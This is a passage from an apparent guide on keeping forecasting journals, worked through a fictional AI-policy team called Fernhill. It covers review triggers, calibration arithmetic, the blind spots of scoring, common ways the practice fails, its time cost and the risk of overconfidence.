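*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) shows how hard it is to choose a good trigger. Its author thinks fear distorts how people in the field see AI risk, and proposes that they reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today", but admits to not knowing how to define that. The first reply objects that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would not count much against their view. A trigger should be something a colleague can check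 and much more likely to occur if the plan or forecast is wrong than if it is right.

Fernhill might choose these:

| Trigger | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| Two predictions made at 90% fail in the same quarter | The team's confidence in general |
| The team's average for prediction 1 moves by 15 points in either direction | The dates |
| An office that asked for a second meeting drops out | Whether Congress wants the bill |
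| Drafting takes 50% longer than planned | Whether the team can deliver |

If five 90% predictions settle each quarter, a well-calibrated team will set off the first trigger in about 8% of quarters. A team whose 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time will set it off in 47% of quarters. A single failure would be a poor trigger, because even the well-calibrated team would have at least one in 41% of quarters.

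The second trigger works in both directions because a team that reviews only after alarming news will keep finding reasons to speed up and never ask whether it has more time than it thought. The extra review can be short. The team rereads the entry, checks the doubtful assumption and judges whether a new decision is needed.

### What a journal cannot catch

A journal compares what happened with what its author expected, so it can't be used to judge whether she wanted the right thing. Fernhill could get an excellent score by predicting every meeting and vote correctly, and still end up with a law that companies satisfy by filling in forms. To question its goal, Fernhill needs a review in which people who disagree with the goal have time to argue.

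A team also learns very little from scores about one-off catastrophes. Suppose one colleague gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2027 and another gives 20%. If you trusted them equally beforehand and the year passes safely, the odds that the first is right rise only to about 54 to 46. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to review the forecasts. The team can score forecasts of warning signs and near misses, but it still has to argue about what those imply for the chance of the catastrophe itself.

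The third blind spot is an assumption that everyone shares. Many people in AI safety believe that work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI does more good than work aimed at a late one. Forethought questions this in the research note described earlier. Fernhill's eight staff could all be well calibrated about AI progress and still be wrong about where their work matters most. Comparing their scores would not reveal this error. Fernhill could ask an outsider to read the plan and list what everyone seems to take for granted, then ask someone to argue against each item.

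### How the practice fails in use

Four kinds of failure leave signs that a reviewer can look for.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned reviews | More and more predictions are past their deadline and unmarked | Make fewer predictions, and mark them at a meeting that already exists |
| Safe questions | Nearly everything comes true, and no answer has changed a plan | Let the colleague with the most doubts write half the questions |
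| Hedged probabilities | Most lie between 40% and 60%, while the same people sound certain in meetings | Ask which probability would justify what they are doing |
| Scores used to punish | After a bad review, people make fewer predictions or move them all towards 50% | Keep scores out of decisions about pay and promotion |

None of these signs is conclusive. Staff may write 50% because they don't know, and a team may have a quarter in which everything goes well. It therefore helps to compare the journal with what people say in meetings. If the director tells a funder that Congress will certainly act and writes 55% in the journal the same week, one of the two statements misrepresents what she believes.

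Punishment tends to cause the other three failures. Someone who expects her manager to use a bad score against her has good reason to pick easy questions, avoid strong claims and skip the review. A manager can reduce that fear by presenting her own worst prediction first.

### Would the time be better spent acting?

If AI may transform the world within two years, grading old predictions can seem like a poor use of time. The time a journal takes is easy to estimate. Suppose Fernhill makes 60 predictions a year. Writing them takes 5 hours at five minutes each. Seven colleagues who spend a minute on each prediction add 7 hours, and marking the results adds 3. Four one-hour reviews with all eight staff add 32, for a total of 47 staff hours a year.

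The four people drafting the bill together work about 32 hours a day, so the journal makes up for the time it takes if it lets Fernhill drop one failing project of that size a day and a half sooner. Nobody has tested in a trial whether journals help teams drop failing projects sooner, but the benefit needed here is small.

The objection is stronger just before a crucial vote, when an hour is worth more than in a quiet week. A choice that Fernhill can undo on Monday doesn't need an entry. In *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, Moore and Tenney (2012) review research and conclude that time pressure makes people work faster but lowers the quality of their work, and that extra time on a task brings smaller and smaller gains. If that holds for journals, the first five minutes are the most valuable, and a team in a hurry should shorten its entries before giving them up.

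### Can a good score cause overconfidence?

A good record can also do harm if it makes a strategist trust herself too much. Experience alone sometimes has this effect. In the hospital simulation, nurses with an average of 12 years' experience were more confident than students (80 compared with 73 out of 100), but both groups were right about 74% of the time. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) found that older people were more certain that they knew the truth when they stated probabilities, though not when they gave ranges. It suggests that a lifetime of experience may increase confidence without improving calibration.

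Neither study tested people who received regular scores, which should keep their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. But the finance chiefs described earlier narrowed their ranges more after a success than they widened them after a miss, so people can give too much weight to a good result.

A good score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone whose 90% predictions come true only 80% of the time in the long run still has about a 23% chance of getting at least 22 out of 25 right. Fernhill can guard against reading too much into a score by always reporting it with the number of predictions, their subject and the longest time any of them took to resolve. A score reported as "22 out of 25, on replies from congressional offices, up to three months ahead" is clearly no reason to trust the director's date for powerful AI.
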